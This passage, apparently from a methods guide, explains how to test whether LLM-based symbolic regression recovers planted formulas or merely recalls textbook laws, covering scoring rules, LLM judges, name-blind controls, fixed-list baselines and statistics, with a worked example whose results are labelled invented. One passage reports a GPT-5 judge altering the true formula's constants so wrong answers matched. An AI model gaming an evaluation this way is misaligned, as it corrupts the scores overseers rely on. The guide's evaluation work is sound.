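Both scores depend on whether exponents count as constants. If a checker replaces every number with a placeholder, 1/r^1.5 and 1/r² have the same structure, and Newton's law is scored as correct for the altered gravity table. A test of recall therefore has to count every planted exponent as structure. *AgenticEvolve* counts integer exponents as structure and treats other constants as free. Taken literally, the rule of Saveliev and colleagues turns P^0.33 into P because 0.33 is a decimal constant, so a linear term would match the fractional powers planted in LSR-Synth.

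Several benchmarks also give partial credit. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count the edits needed to turn one expression tree into the other and divide by the total number of nodes in both trees. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* asks GPT-4o for a grade between 0 and 1. Such scores help developers see progress, but they give too much credit to recalled answers. For example, Newton's law differs from the r^1.5 law in one of nine nodes, so the distance between them is 1/18, or 0.056, where 0 means identical.

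Zhang and colleagues limit this generosity. An equivalent formula scores 1, and any other scores

0.5 × (tree similarity × variable F1 × operator F1)^(1/3)

Newton's law would still score about 0.49 on the r^1.5 table with the same tree distance, but counting that as half a discovery would be misleading.

### Checking whether two formulas are equivalent

The same formula can be written in very different ways. For example, 1 / (x² + 1/x²) equals x² / (1 + x⁴) wherever x is not zero. Algebra software can check this by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result to zero. No program can do this for every pair, because the general problem is undecidable. Software can also run out of time on a pair that is equivalent.

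Kahlmeyer and colleagues try several kinds of algebraic simplification and count two formulas as different if none succeeds, so the resulting recovery rate is a lower bound. For an upper bound, they evaluate both formulas at 1,000 random points between −100 and 100 and check whether the difference or the ratio stays constant. The two bounds agreed in their analysis, so they use only the numerical check, which is several orders of magnitude faster.

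Checks that accept a constant ratio count 2x² / (1 + x⁴) as equivalent to the planted formula, x² / (1 + x⁴), but not x² / (1 + 2x⁴). The choice of test inputs also matters. Between 0 and 0.1, x² differs from the planted formula by at most 0.01%, so a check with a loose tolerance would accept x² as equivalent.

Fitted constants are rarely exact, so a direct numerical comparison can reject an answer with the right structure. The tester can avoid this by keeping the exponents in the returned formula fixed and refitting its constants to noise-free values of the planted formula over a wide range. If the error falls nearly to zero, the returned structure can express the planted formula. A formula with superfluous terms can also pass this test, because the refit can set their coefficients to zero.

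*AgenticEvolve* deals with superfluous terms by sorting answers into three groups:

- exact, if the structure matches
- correct with negligible extra terms, if removing each extra term changes the output by less than a thousandth of the target's standard deviation
- not recovered

A missing term never counts as negligible. To be in either successful group, an answer must also have an error below a thousandth of the standard deviation at every training point, with and without the extra terms. The same script applied these rules to all 60 runs, regardless of method.

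### Language models as judges

Methods return formulas as text, Python functions or whole classes, which algebra software often can't read directly. *LLM-SRBench* therefore has GPT-4o judge whether the returned formula is equivalent to the correct one. A program removes comments and replaces the constants with placeholders, and GPT-4o explains its reasoning before answering yes or no. Two of the developers also judged 130 cases, and GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict in 123 (94.6%).

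This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because most answers on the benchmark are wrong. If only 13 of the 130 formulas were correct, a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the humans 90% of the time. GPT-4o's seven disagreements with the humans could also turn a true symbolic accuracy of 10% into a measured accuracy anywhere from 4.6% to 15.4%, depending on their direction. The paper doesn't break the disagreements down into false matches and missed matches.

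Saveliev and colleagues used GPT-5, a newer model, as the judge and found in its logs that it commonly changed the constants in the true formula, for instance to zero, so that some of the true terms disappeared and the rest matched the method's answer. In the example, if the planted formula is written as a·x² / (1 + b·x⁴), setting b to zero leaves a·x², so the wrong answer matches. Saveliev and colleagues added a line to the prompt stating that the true formula is always correct and that the judge should not consider altering its constants, but they don't report how much this changed the scores.

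The original prompt may have inflated the scores in *LLM-SRBench*, where LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini averaged about 13.5% symbolic accuracy on LSR-Synth. *SR-Scientist* reports only 4.7% for LLM-SR with the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B and the same limit of 1,000 calls. Saveliev and colleagues report 1.4% with GPT-4o-mini and a limit of 300,000 tokens. The limits and settings differ too much to attribute these gaps to the judge alone, but the gaps are a good reason not to compare symbolic accuracy between papers.

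Li and colleagues have GPT-OSS-120B judge each pair ten times, and they send any pair without a unanimous verdict to humans. They attribute this procedure to SR-Scientist's developers. The fixed-library study of LSR-Synth also requires all judgments to agree. Repetition catches occasional errors, but a model that misinterprets the task may make the same error all ten times.

The tester can measure such mistakes by giving the judge pairs of formulas already known to be equivalent or not. A program can produce equivalent pairs by rearranging formulas, and non-equivalent pairs by deleting a term or changing an exponent. The tester should report the error rate for each kind separately and include the original laws among the non-equivalent pairs.

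It is safer to use the language model only to translate answers. Saveliev and colleagues have GPT-5 convert each answer into a standard format, and a program then compares the terms. The tester can check the translation by running the original code and the translated formula on the same inputs.

### Why good predictions don't settle the question of recall

Suppose x² is a textbook law and the tester has altered it to x² / (1 + x⁴). One method returns x² without using the data. Another fits a polynomial and returns x² − x⁶, whose relative error is x⁸ in size, at most 0.4% on the narrow range. Both pass at a 10% tolerance, although only the second used the data. A 1% tolerance would reject x² but still pass the polynomial, which becomes negative beyond x = 1. Both answers fail on symbolic accuracy, so the tester has to look at the formulas to see that one is the original law and the other an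 approximation of the altered one.

Results on LSR-Synth show how often good predictions come from the wrong formula:

| Method and language model | Within tolerance | Symbolic accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SR-Scientist, GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% (1% tolerance) | 7.0% |
| SR-Scientist, GLM-4.5-Air | 48.3% (1% tolerance) | 7.8% |
| SR-Scientist with PostDiag, Qwen3.5-27B | 35.7% (1% tolerance) | 7.2% |
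| IGSR, GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% (10% tolerance) | 5.6% |

The scores can also rank methods differently. On the rearranged Feynman equations, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, *LLM-SRBench* reports that LaSR beat LLM-SR on accuracy within tolerance, 50.5% to 39.6%, but trailed it on symbolic accuracy, 6.3% to 31.5%. In SciLaws-Bench, GPT-6's fit to real data barely predicted its recovery of the altered law for the same problem.

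Out-of-distribution tests give better evidence that a method recovered the formula, but they don't prove it. *LLM-SRBench* reports a strong correlation between symbolic accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy across combinations of method and model, which its developers take as support for their judge. But a correlation between averages doesn't show that a particular formula is right. On the materials problems, IGSR scored 92.8% within the training range and 95.2% outside it, yet its symbolic accuracy was zero. According to Saveliev and colleagues, it tended to replace the planted temperature terms with other combinations that predicted well.

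The data may be partly responsible. *AgenticEvolve* points out that the planted formula in these problems reduces to a function of strain alone along the line of sampled points, and scores answers against this reduced formula. Strain and temperature would then rise together, so a method couldn't separate their effects. If the test points at higher temperatures continue the same line, the out-of-distribution test can't separate them either.

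Xie and colleagues deliberately chose prediction scores because real problems rarely come with a known formula and different formulas can predict almost identically from limited, noisy data. That is reasonable for comparing methods meant for real data. In a planted benchmark, however, the tester knows the formula, and scoring only predictions wastes the main advantage of planting one.

### Why an exact match is too strict for noisy data

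Noise moves fitted constants away from their planted values even when the structure is right. A formula with p fitted constants typically misses the planted values by about

s · √(p/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of rows. With five constants, 4,000 rows and noise at a tenth of the target's standard deviation, the typical error is 0.35% of that standard deviation. The limit of 0.1% at every training point in *AgenticEvolve* suits noise-free data, but here it would reject most correct answers. The tester should scale the limit to the noise.

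A tester could accept each constant if the planted value lies within its 95% confidence interval. But with five constants, about 23% of correct fits would fail on at least one, if the errors are independent. A joint interval for all the constants avoids this. For exponents, the interval should also exclude the original value. If the planted exponent is 1.5 and the original is 2, an estimate of 1.49 ± 0.03 supports the planted one, but 1.7 ± 0.4 is consistent with both.

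Small terms can be missing for good reasons. Saveliev and colleagues also tested IGSR on a simulation of lung-cancer treatment whose equations have seven terms. In 12 of 25 runs, it found the same six terms. No run found the seventh, a quadratic effect of the radiation dose. The researchers call this term negligible, although its coefficient implies an effect up to a fifth as large as the linear dose effect at the highest dose. Scoring by exact match would count all 25 runs as failures and would not distinguish finding six of the seven terms from finding none.

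### A small set of scores

For most planted formulas, four results are enough:

- the share of answers with the right structure, sorted into the three groups from *AgenticEvolve*, with exponents counted as structure and the error limit scaled to the noise
- the share of planted terms found, together with the share of returned terms that are correct
- the error on noise-free inputs outside the training range, where the planted formula and its main rivals clearly differ
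- for altered laws, the share of answers that are the original law

Structural match should be the headline result because it most directly measures whether the method found the planted formula. A script can check it by refitting the returned formula, leaving only the unclear cases to people. The term score separates near misses from complete failures. The out-of-distribution error doesn't depend on how the formula is written, so it can expose mistakes in the structural check. If a supposedly correct formula predicts badly in the new range, either its constants are poor or the checker was wrong. Counting how often the method returns the original law instead of the planted one shows how many of the wrong answers are likely recall.

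Evaluators should count runs that crash or return an unreadable formula as failures, as Li and colleagues do. Otherwise, a method could improve its score by answering only the easy problems. Planted patterns in tables may have no formula to compare, so evaluators can test each claim by intervention.

Accuracy within the training range is still worth recording because it helps explain failures. A wrong formula that fits almost perfectly suggests the data allowed a good approximation, while one that fits badly suggests the search never got close.

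## Comparison runs that show what produced a success

A structural match shows that a method found the planted formula, but not how. The formula may have come from the data rows, from the column names, or from a numerical search that would have found it without a language model. To tell which, the tester repeats the test with one thing changed and keeps everything else the same, including the problems, the number of model calls, the fitting code and the scoring.

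| Run | What the tester changes | What a lower score than the full method's suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | nothing | (reference run) |
| Data-blind | removes the rows | the data mattered |
| Name-blind | replaces names and description with neutral labels | the names mattered, through recall or a domain prior |
| Misleading names | gives columns each other's names | the names outweighed the data |
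| Shuffled outcomes | puts the target values in random order | the link between inputs and outcome mattered |
| Semantics-free search | replaces the language model with a program that proposes candidates | the language model mattered |

Testers also use data-blind runs to screen formulas before a test. A data-blind run used for comparison should allow as many attempts as the full method gets. In most methods, removing the data also removes feedback, because the model receives a score for each candidate and those scores can't be calculated without the data.

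Shuffling the outcomes leaves the values in each column unchanged, but the rows no longer follow the planted formula. The program still fits and scores candidates, and the model still uses this feedback to revise them. If the method returns the planted formula anyway, the formula must have come from the names or the model's general expectations. Nafar and colleagues' random car prices worked in much the same way.

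A shuffled run can also show that a success criterion is too lax for a small table. A linear formula with five fitted coefficients and an intercept explains on average 5/29, or 17%, of the variation in 30 shuffled rows. The best formula from a search over thousands can explain much more.

For the run with misleading names, suppose the tester swaps the labels "distance" and "mass 1" in a table generated from Newton's law. In terms of the new labels, the right answer is

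F = G · distance · m₂ / (mass 1)²

A method that returns the textbook form when the names are misleading has relied on the names. The most useful comparison is with the name-blind run, because neither run has helpful names. If the method scores lower with misleading names than with neutral ones, the misleading names led it away from the answer the data supported.

The semantics-free search needs the same rows, fitting code and budget as the full method. Budgets are hard to match exactly because a language model call and a numerical fit use different amounts of compute, so it helps to report both the total time and the number of formulas fitted.

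These differences don't add up to 100% of a success. In the earlier example with 193,536 possible formulas, a method needed about 2,320 rows without prior knowledge, according to the guide, and about 1,000 if prior knowledge narrowed the choice to 50 formulas. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows and the full method finds the formula. The name-blind run may well fail because too many other formulas remain possible, and a data-blind guess among the 50 is right only one time in 50. Taking away either the names or the data then removes most of the success, because the method needed both.

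### Hiding the names of known equations

*LLM-ACES* includes a name-blind comparison on ODEBench, a set of 63 systems of differential equations that describe how quantities change over time. Many come from a standard textbook on nonlinear dynamics and cover subjects such as epidemics, pendulums and lasers. Qwen3-32B refined its equations over 100 iterations, as in the paper's test on the Feynman equations.

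The model exactly recovered 17 of the 63 systems when the prompt used the original names, and 2 when it used neutral labels such as x₀ and x₁ and omitted all subject terms. The error fell to almost nothing within a few iterations with the original names, but levelled off at about 10⁻⁴ with the neutral prompt.

Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Both runs used the same systems, so only the systems whose results differed between runs matter. Even if the two runs had no successes in common, 17 of the 19 differences would favour the named version. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

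The paper attributes the gap to recall of known equations, but hiding the names also removes legitimate domain knowledge. One of the systems is "population growth with carrying capacity". A biologist who had forgotten the equation would still know that growth must slow as the population approaches a limit, and would look for a term with that effect. Given only the label x₀, the biologist couldn't use that knowledge. The drop from 17 to 2 therefore combines lost recall and lost domain knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

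Neutral labels don't remove all recall. ODEBench includes the chaotic Lorenz system with its usual constants, 10, 28 and 8/3. A model that has found the first equation, 10 · (x₁ − x₀), might recognise the system and write the other two from memory.

To separate recall from domain knowledge, the tester can also compare scores with and without names on invented formulas. The model can't recall those formulas as a whole, so if hiding the names lowers its score, that is mostly because it can no longer use what it knows about the field and its familiar terms. If the drop is much larger on known equations than on equally difficult invented ones, the extra drop probably comes from blocking recall.

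The 17 and 2 come from this simple loop of proposals. The method the paper introduces, LLM-ACES, always uses neutral labels. In LLM-ACES, the language model chooses which operators to allow, PySR searches for equations that use them, and a program requests new measurements where the candidate equations' predictions differ most. With GPT-4o-mini, LLM-ACES recovered 38 of the 63 systems completely. PySR alone recovered 2 from a fixed dataset, but 28 when a standard optimisation program chose the measurements. Better measurements alone can therefore account for most of the improvement over PySR.

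The paper also reports a run that replaced the language model with a simple program favouring operators that had worked before. This run recovered 23 of 30 systems, compared with 26 for the full method. According to the paper, this shows that the model's "semantic priors" contribute. However, the prompts contained no scientific names, so any contribution probably came from general mathematical knowledge. A net gain of three systems in single runs could also be luck. Even if the runs differed on only three systems, all in the language model's favour, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in four.

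### Disguising the values as well as the names

Neutral names may not prevent recall, because a model can recognize what a table contains from its numbers. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tested this with the boiling points of 45 compounds from Wikipedia. They used nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and most of the nine could reproduce many of these values exactly. Each prompt gave 30 compounds with their boiling points and asked for that of another compound.

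To detect recall, they took the predictions whose first digit was right and counted how often the second digit was right too. A rough estimate gets the second digit right about 10% of the time, while a memorised value gets it right nearly always. (A very accurate estimate would also score above 10%, so the measure is not perfect.) They then compared undisguised prompts with five kinds of disguise:

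| Disguise | Second digit also right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Property name hidden | 83% |
| Values rescaled, property name given | 52% |
| Property name hidden and values rescaled | 27% |
| Chemistry terms removed and structures disguised | 18% |
| Chemistry terms removed, structures disguised and values rescaled | 13% |

Hiding the property name hardly helped because the 30 examples still had their original values. If a table lists water at 100 and ethanol at 78, the numbers are obviously boiling points, even if the heading doesn't name the property. Once a model has identified the property, it can supply the remaining values from memory.

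Rescaling was more effective, but the strongest models could often undo it. Busch and colleagues reversed the sign of the values and fitted them into the range from 0 to 100. The true values for two compounds are enough to work out such a change. If water's boiling point appears as 50 and ethanol's as 61, each additional degree lowers the rescaled value by 0.5, so acetone, which boils at 56 °C, must appear as 72. With rescaled values and the property name given, Gemini 2.5 Flash still got the second digit right 79% of the time, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 nano dropped to zero. Models released in late 2026 are stronger than all nine models tested, so a tester can't assume that rescaling would work on them.

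Recall fell close to chance only when the researchers disguised the structures as well as rescaling the values. The prompts describe each molecule with a text code, such as c1ccccc1 for benzene. Replacing every character with another keeps the pattern but hides the compound. With both changes, no model was clearly above chance, though 45 compounds are too few to rule out some remaining recall.

For a planted formula, the tester can multiply each column by its own random constant. This changes only the constants in the formula, so an r² term is still an r² term. Adding an offset to an input is riskier because it can make the formula longer and harder to find. If the table lists r′ = r + 3 instead of r, the term 1/r² becomes 1/(r′ − 3)². But multiplication keeps the ratios between values, so a model might still recognise the planets from their relative distances to the Sun. Generating new input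 values avoids this.

Busch and colleagues also tested three well-known chemistry datasets from before 2018 and found no sign that the models had memorised their values. The models got the second digit right 11 to 18% of the time, close to chance. Full disguise still lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the true values from 0.72 to 0.35 on the dataset measuring how readily compounds dissolve in fat rather than water. On the dataset for solubility in water, the correlation fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. The models had 1,000 examples in both cases.

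They suggest that a collapse like the first one indicates contamination or shallow heuristics. But their recall test found no memorised values in that dataset, so the model probably lost useful knowledge of chemistry instead. A low name-blind score is weak evidence of recall unless a separate test finds memorised values.

Names can also hurt performance. On the third dataset, which contains the energies needed to break molecules into atoms, full disguise raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation from 0.06 to 0.44. A misleading prior might explain this, but the disguise also converted values between roughly −500 and −2,500 into numbers from 0 to 100, which the models may handle better. To find out, the tester would need to change the names and the scale in separate runs.

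### Masked columns in tables

*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for ordinary tables. Four models predicted a category, such as whether a loan would be repaid, first with the real column and category names and then with labels like "Feature 2" and "Class 1". On six fairly recent datasets, masking the names lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons. The average drop across all 24 was 20.1 percentage points.

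Memorised records can't explain most of the accuracy lost to masking. According to the paper, two of the datasets came out after the newest of the four models, and two others contain artificial records from 2025. Masking lowered accuracy by an average of 19.3 points on these four datasets, compared with 21.7 on the two older ones. The names therefore helped about as much on tables the models could not have seen, which suggests that the models were using general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues caution that masking alone can't prove that the models hadn't memorised the data.

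The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the models received no solved examples. A model that sees "Feature 2" and has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1" has nothing to base its answer on. On a dataset about brain tumours, three of the four models scored 85 to 89% with names and 33 to 35% without. The lower scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the models swapped the two labels. A more informative comparison would include the same solved examples in both versions, so that a model could learn from them and succeed on the masked one.

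Some methods also depend on names by design. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) prompts a language model to invent new columns for a table using its prior knowledge of the field. A name-blind run removes information that such a method is supposed to use.

### A fixed list in place of the language model

A name-blind run still uses a language model, so it can't show whether the method needs one. Yao and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's suggestions with a fixed list of mathematical terms on the 129 LSR-Synth tasks, which combine known scientific mechanisms with invented terms.

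For each variable v, the fixed list contains

v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|ᵃ

where a is a constant to be fitted. With some products of two variables, this makes 30 candidates for a task with two variables. The language model proposed 14 terms per task, and a program added up to 20 products. The model saw the range of each column and some computed features, such as whether the curve levelled off, but no rows. In one version it also received the variable names and a description of the field, while in the other it got neutral labels.

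The same program then built a formula from each list:

1. It started with every variable on its own, each with a fitted coefficient.
2. It tried adding each candidate in turn and refitted all the constants every time.
3. It kept the candidate that reduced the error most.
4. It repeated this for up to five rounds, stopping early if the error fell by less than 0.1% or was already negligible.

With two variables and the fixed list, this takes at most about 130 trial additions. Yao and colleagues ran every condition four times, each with a different random seed. The seed determined the 800 training rows, which were the same for all conditions. The table gives average success rates. For the first column, predictions for more than 95% of the test points within the training range had to be within 1% of the true value. The second column required an NMSE below 10⁻⁸ both inside and outside that range,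 and the third gives symbolic accuracy.

| Source of candidates | Within 1% | Near-zero error in both ranges | Right structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Language model, with names | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, without names | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Fixed list and model with names | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Fixed list and model without names | 77.7% | 40.9% | 20.2% |

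Names helped the language model on every measure, even though the complete formulas were new. But the knowledge that names brought in added almost nothing beyond the fixed list. At the 1% tolerance, the model's candidates with names succeeded in 257 of the 516 runs, and the fixed list also succeeded in 254 of those.

The combined list also failed in the other three runs. The program searched the merged list from the beginning instead of choosing the better of two finished formulas, so a candidate that looked good in the first round could lead it away from a solution. The last two rows of the table therefore understate what the language model found.

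This matters most for symbolic accuracy. With names, the model's candidates led to the right structure in 42 runs, including 26 where the fixed list had failed. The combined search lost all 26. If it had kept them, symbolic accuracy would have been 23.8% instead of 18.8%. Part of the model's advantage over the fixed list may come from the scoring, because the fixed list uses |v|ᵃ for powers and the judge doesn't automatically accept a formula with an absolute value as equivalent to one without it.

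The comparison between the first two rows is also slightly unfair to the language model. It had to propose all its terms at once, whereas in LLM-SR it could revise them after seeing how well they fitted. Its list could also be shorter than the fixed one. In single runs with four models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, adding the candidates each model named changed the number of solved tasks by between −3 and +2. The study has no results for the much stronger models of late 2026.

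### New formulas made of familiar parts

A formula can be new even if none of its components are. Three of LSR-Synth's growth laws have the form

dP/dt = a · P − b · P² + c · P^0.33

This combination may not appear in any textbook, but P, P² and a free power of P are all on the fixed list. A program with no information about populations only has to select the right terms and fit the constants. Its success shows that it recovered an unseen formula from data, which is what LSR-Synth is meant to test, but is no evidence that scientific knowledge was necessary.

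The fixed list also passed many tasks without finding the formula, succeeding on 77.7% at the 1% tolerance but getting the right structure in only 19.8%. Some planted parts aren't on the list, such as the saturating fraction A² / (1 + β · A⁴) in the chemistry tasks, so any success on those tasks at the 1% tolerance is an approximation. The share of formulas that consist entirely of parts from the list is therefore lower than 77.7%.

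A small removal experiment gives similar evidence. For each of 15 tasks, Yao and colleagues removed the kind of term the task needed, such as all exponentials. As a control, they removed the same number of irrelevant terms. At the 1% tolerance, success was 53% without the necessary terms and 63% in the control, a difference of 10 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 21.7), which they treat as inconclusive. Under the stricter requirement of near-zero error in both ranges, success was about 2% without the necessary terms and 22% in the control, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Testers should therefore use a strict score when checking whether a component was necessary.

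Yao and colleagues claim that a high score on LSR-Synth can't by itself show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge. They don't conclude that language models are useless for symbolic regression, and they limit their conclusions to one snapshot of the benchmark and to the lists and search budgets they tested.

### Choosing a strong enough comparison program

Published scores on the same 129 tasks show how much the conclusion depends on the comparison program:

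| Method | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Right structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PySR, no language model | 29.5% | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 18.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 49.4% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list, no language model | 77.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |

At the 1% tolerance, SR-Scientist scores 34 points higher than PySR and 14 points lower than the fixed list. If PySR were the only comparison, readers might credit the language model with the whole 34 points. Neither difference isolates the model's contribution, because the methods also differ in how they search, how they fit constants and how long they run.

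A program without a language model can also solve some tasks that the fixed list can't. Yao and colleagues took 30 tasks that an earlier run with the list had failed to solve and gave them to a more powerful search program, which evolves whole formulas. It solved between 16 and 21 of them, depending on the seed. If a language model succeeds where one simple program fails, the tester should try a better program before crediting the model's knowledge.

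### Saving search time

Even if a semantics-free search finds the same formula, a language model could help find it sooner. Trying all 193,536 formulas in the earlier example takes about 32 minutes. If a model narrows the choice to 50 that include the right one, fitting takes half a second, plus the time for the model's own call. Both methods would have a success rate of 100%, so the benefit would be visible only in a record of the time taken or the number of fits.

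The comparison by Xie and colleagues best supports this argument. Their search controller, LLM-PySR, uses the language model only to choose the settings for PySR's search. On 74 Feynman equations, it predicted more accurately than PySR alone with an equivalent computing budget. It used 4.1% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as LLM-SR and 3.2% as many as DrSR, a related method.

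Choosing search settings takes far fewer tokens than writing formulas. That doesn't show that using a language model saves time over using none, since PySR alone uses no tokens. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the model helps, but the Feynman equations are the ones models are most likely to remember. A model that recognises the formula for radioactive decay can set PySR to include exponentials, which is a hint from memory. A name-blind run would show how much of the accuracy gain depends on such hints.

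Xie and colleagues used LLM-PySR to predict how many charging cycles a battery will last. It returned a short formula based on the largest drop in the discharge curve between cycles 10 and 100, which explained 83% of the variation among 40 test batteries. Battery researchers have used changes between these two cycles as predictors since 2019, so the choice of quantity may have come from the model's training data rather than from the battery data.

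Comparisons of search time also need to use the same data. *LLM-ACES* reports that PySR still had an error of about 2 × 10⁻³ after 625 seconds, while a short version of LLM-ACES reached about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 250 seconds. But LLM-ACES had also requested measurements from a new starting point, and PySR had not. When data collection and budget were matched on 15 systems, the median error was effectively zero for both the full method (4 × 10⁻¹⁹) and the program that replaced the language model (about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷).

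### When nobody knows which parts to include

A language model might also supply components that a fixed list lacks. To test this, Yao and colleagues reduced the fixed list to powers and products of the variables, then added the model's candidates.

| Source of candidates | Within 1% | Right structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| The same and model with names | 58.1% | 10.1% |
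| The same and model without names | 49.8% | 5.0% |

The model's suggestions more than doubled the success rate, and this time the combined search kept nearly all of that gain. It solved 141 of the 144 runs in which only the model's candidates with names had succeeded at the 1% tolerance.

But this test favours the language model. The missing parts were exponentials, logarithms, sines and free powers, which almost every symbolic regression program includes. The prompt also named these families and told the model to cover them. Nearly three quarters of the gain at the 1% tolerance remained when the model had no variable names, so most of the gain came from general mathematical knowledge rather than knowledge of the field.

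A harder test would plant a component that specialists know but standard lists omit, and leave it out of the prompt. Yao and colleagues recommend something similar, a separate group of tasks containing kinds of terms that the method's developers haven't seen in advance. The tester would run these tasks with the fixed list, with the model's candidates, and with both, using real names and then neutral ones each time. If the only runs that succeed are those that use real names and include the model's candidates, the missing component came from the model's knowledge of the field. The planted formula as a whole would still have to be new, because otherwise the model could have remembered it.

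In another small experiment, Yao and colleagues gave four language models and a search program the same terms and asked each to combine them into a formula. The models solved at most one of ten tasks, while the program solved between three and seven. This is consistent with the design of LLM-PySR, where the model suggests what to search for and a program builds the formulas.

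## A complete test worked through

This example tests an imaginary method on the grammar with eight variables, and all its results are invented. In each run, a language model writes 200 candidate formulas over ten rounds. A program fits their constants and submits the candidate with the lowest error. The tester fixes these choices before the first run:

| Decision | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Formulas | 40, drawn at random from the 108,864 structures left after merging duplicates |
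| Variables | eight columns, of which three matter, all ranging from 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Functions | x, x², √x, ln(1 + x), x/(1 + x) and exp(−x) |
| Rows | 2,320 |
| Noise | added to the target only, at 10% of its standard deviation |
| Seeds | three, each with new rows and new random choices by the model |
| Main score | right structure in at least two of the three seeds |
| Other scores | share of true variables found, and error on noise-free inputs from 2.5 to 5 |
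| Main comparison | full method against name-blind run |

The tester invents a scientific setting for each formula. The three variables that matter get names a specialist would expect to matter, assigned in random order, and the other five get names of things that should make no difference. The names therefore reveal which columns to use but not how to combine them, which leaves 1,944 possible structures.

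### One formula and its prompts

One of the 40 formulas is

y = 6 · √x₂ · exp(−x₄) + 0.5 · x₇²

In its invented setting, y is the growth of an alga in a tank, x₂ is light, x₄ is copper and x₇ is nitrate. The other columns are shelf height, sensor age, wall thickness, lid weight and distance from the door. All values are multiples of a standard amount.

The tester first checks that the data can distinguish this formula from others in the grammar. The closest alternative replaces √x₂ with x₂/(1 + x₂), which is almost proportional to √x₂ when x₂ is between 0.5 and 2.5. According to the earlier sample-size guide, fewer than 500 rows are enough to reject this alternative, so 2,320 rows are sufficient. The out-of-distribution score also helps separate the two formulas, because the alternative's light term is 22% too low at x₂ = 5.

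Every prompt lists the allowed functions, the input ranges and the required answer format. The rest depends on the run:

| Run | Names and description | Data and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | growth of an alga, with the eight real names | 50 sample rows, and the error of each earlier candidate |
| Data-blind | same as the full method | no rows, and earlier candidates without errors |
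| Name-blind | "find a formula for y", with columns x₁ to x₈ | same as the full method |
| Misleading names | the alga again, but light, copper and nitrate trade labels with shelf height, sensor age and wall thickness | same as the full method |
| Semantics-free search | no prompt | a program fits structures in a fixed random order for three minutes, the time the full method takes |

In the data-blind run, the model also writes 200 candidates but has to choose one itself. If the tester accepted a match anywhere among the 200, a model that picked the right columns would succeed by luck on about 10% of the formulas (200 out of 1,944).

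### Counting formulas, not runs

These are the invented results:

| Run | Formulas solved, out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 20 |
| Data-blind | 0 |
| Name-blind | 11 |
| Misleading names | 5 |
| Semantics-free search | 7 |

The full method's success rate is 50%, with a standard error of

√( 0.5 × 0.5 / 40 ) = 0.079

or 7.9 percentage points. Treating the three seeds as 120 independent results would reduce this to 4.6 points, but seeds of the same formula tend to succeed or fail together. *cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a computer five times each and got full credit every time on 42 of them, four times on two, and never on the other six. Counting all 250 attempts as independent gives a standard error of about 2.1 points, while counting tasks gives 4.6.

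Extra seeds are therefore a poor substitute for extra formulas. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou and Wen, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems and estimated that repeated runs could narrow a confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. A few seeds are still worthwhile, because a single run can be lucky. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

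Many evaluations use too few problems for precise results. *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (2026) used only 17 of the 111 rearranged Feynman equations because of cost. At a 50% success rate, 17 problems give a standard error of 12 percentage points.

The usual way to turn a standard error into a confidence interval is to assume a normal distribution, as Miller (2024) does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that this makes the intervals too narrow for small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For 20 successes in 40 trials, the Wilson interval is 35% to 65%.

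The normal approximation fails for the data-blind run because zero successes give a standard error of zero. The earlier formula for repeated failures still works, and after 40 failures it allows a true success rate of up to 7.2%. The random draw gives a much tighter limit. A model that knows which three columns matter has a 1 in 1,944 chance of guessing the structure, so even one success in 40 would be surprising.

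### Comparing two runs on the same formulas

The full method and the name-blind run attempted the same formulas, so the tester compares them formula by formula:

| | Name-blind run succeeded | Name-blind run failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method succeeded | 8 | 12 |
| Full method failed | 3 | 17 |

The 25 formulas on which the runs agree don't help to choose between them. If names made no difference, each of the other 15 would be equally likely to favour either run. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

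p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 0.035

This is the exact version of McNemar's test. Chandrahas's (2026) *evalci*, a free software package for such comparisons, uses it when fewer than 25 results differ.

The difference in success rates is 22.5 points, but a rough 95% interval is 5 to 40 points. Even if the true rates equaled the observed ones, repeating the test with 40 new formulas would give p < 0.05 a little under 60% of the time.

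The tester made four comparisons, so at least one could look significant by luck. Suppose the other three were:

| Comparison | Solved only by the first | Solved only by the second | p | p after Holm's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
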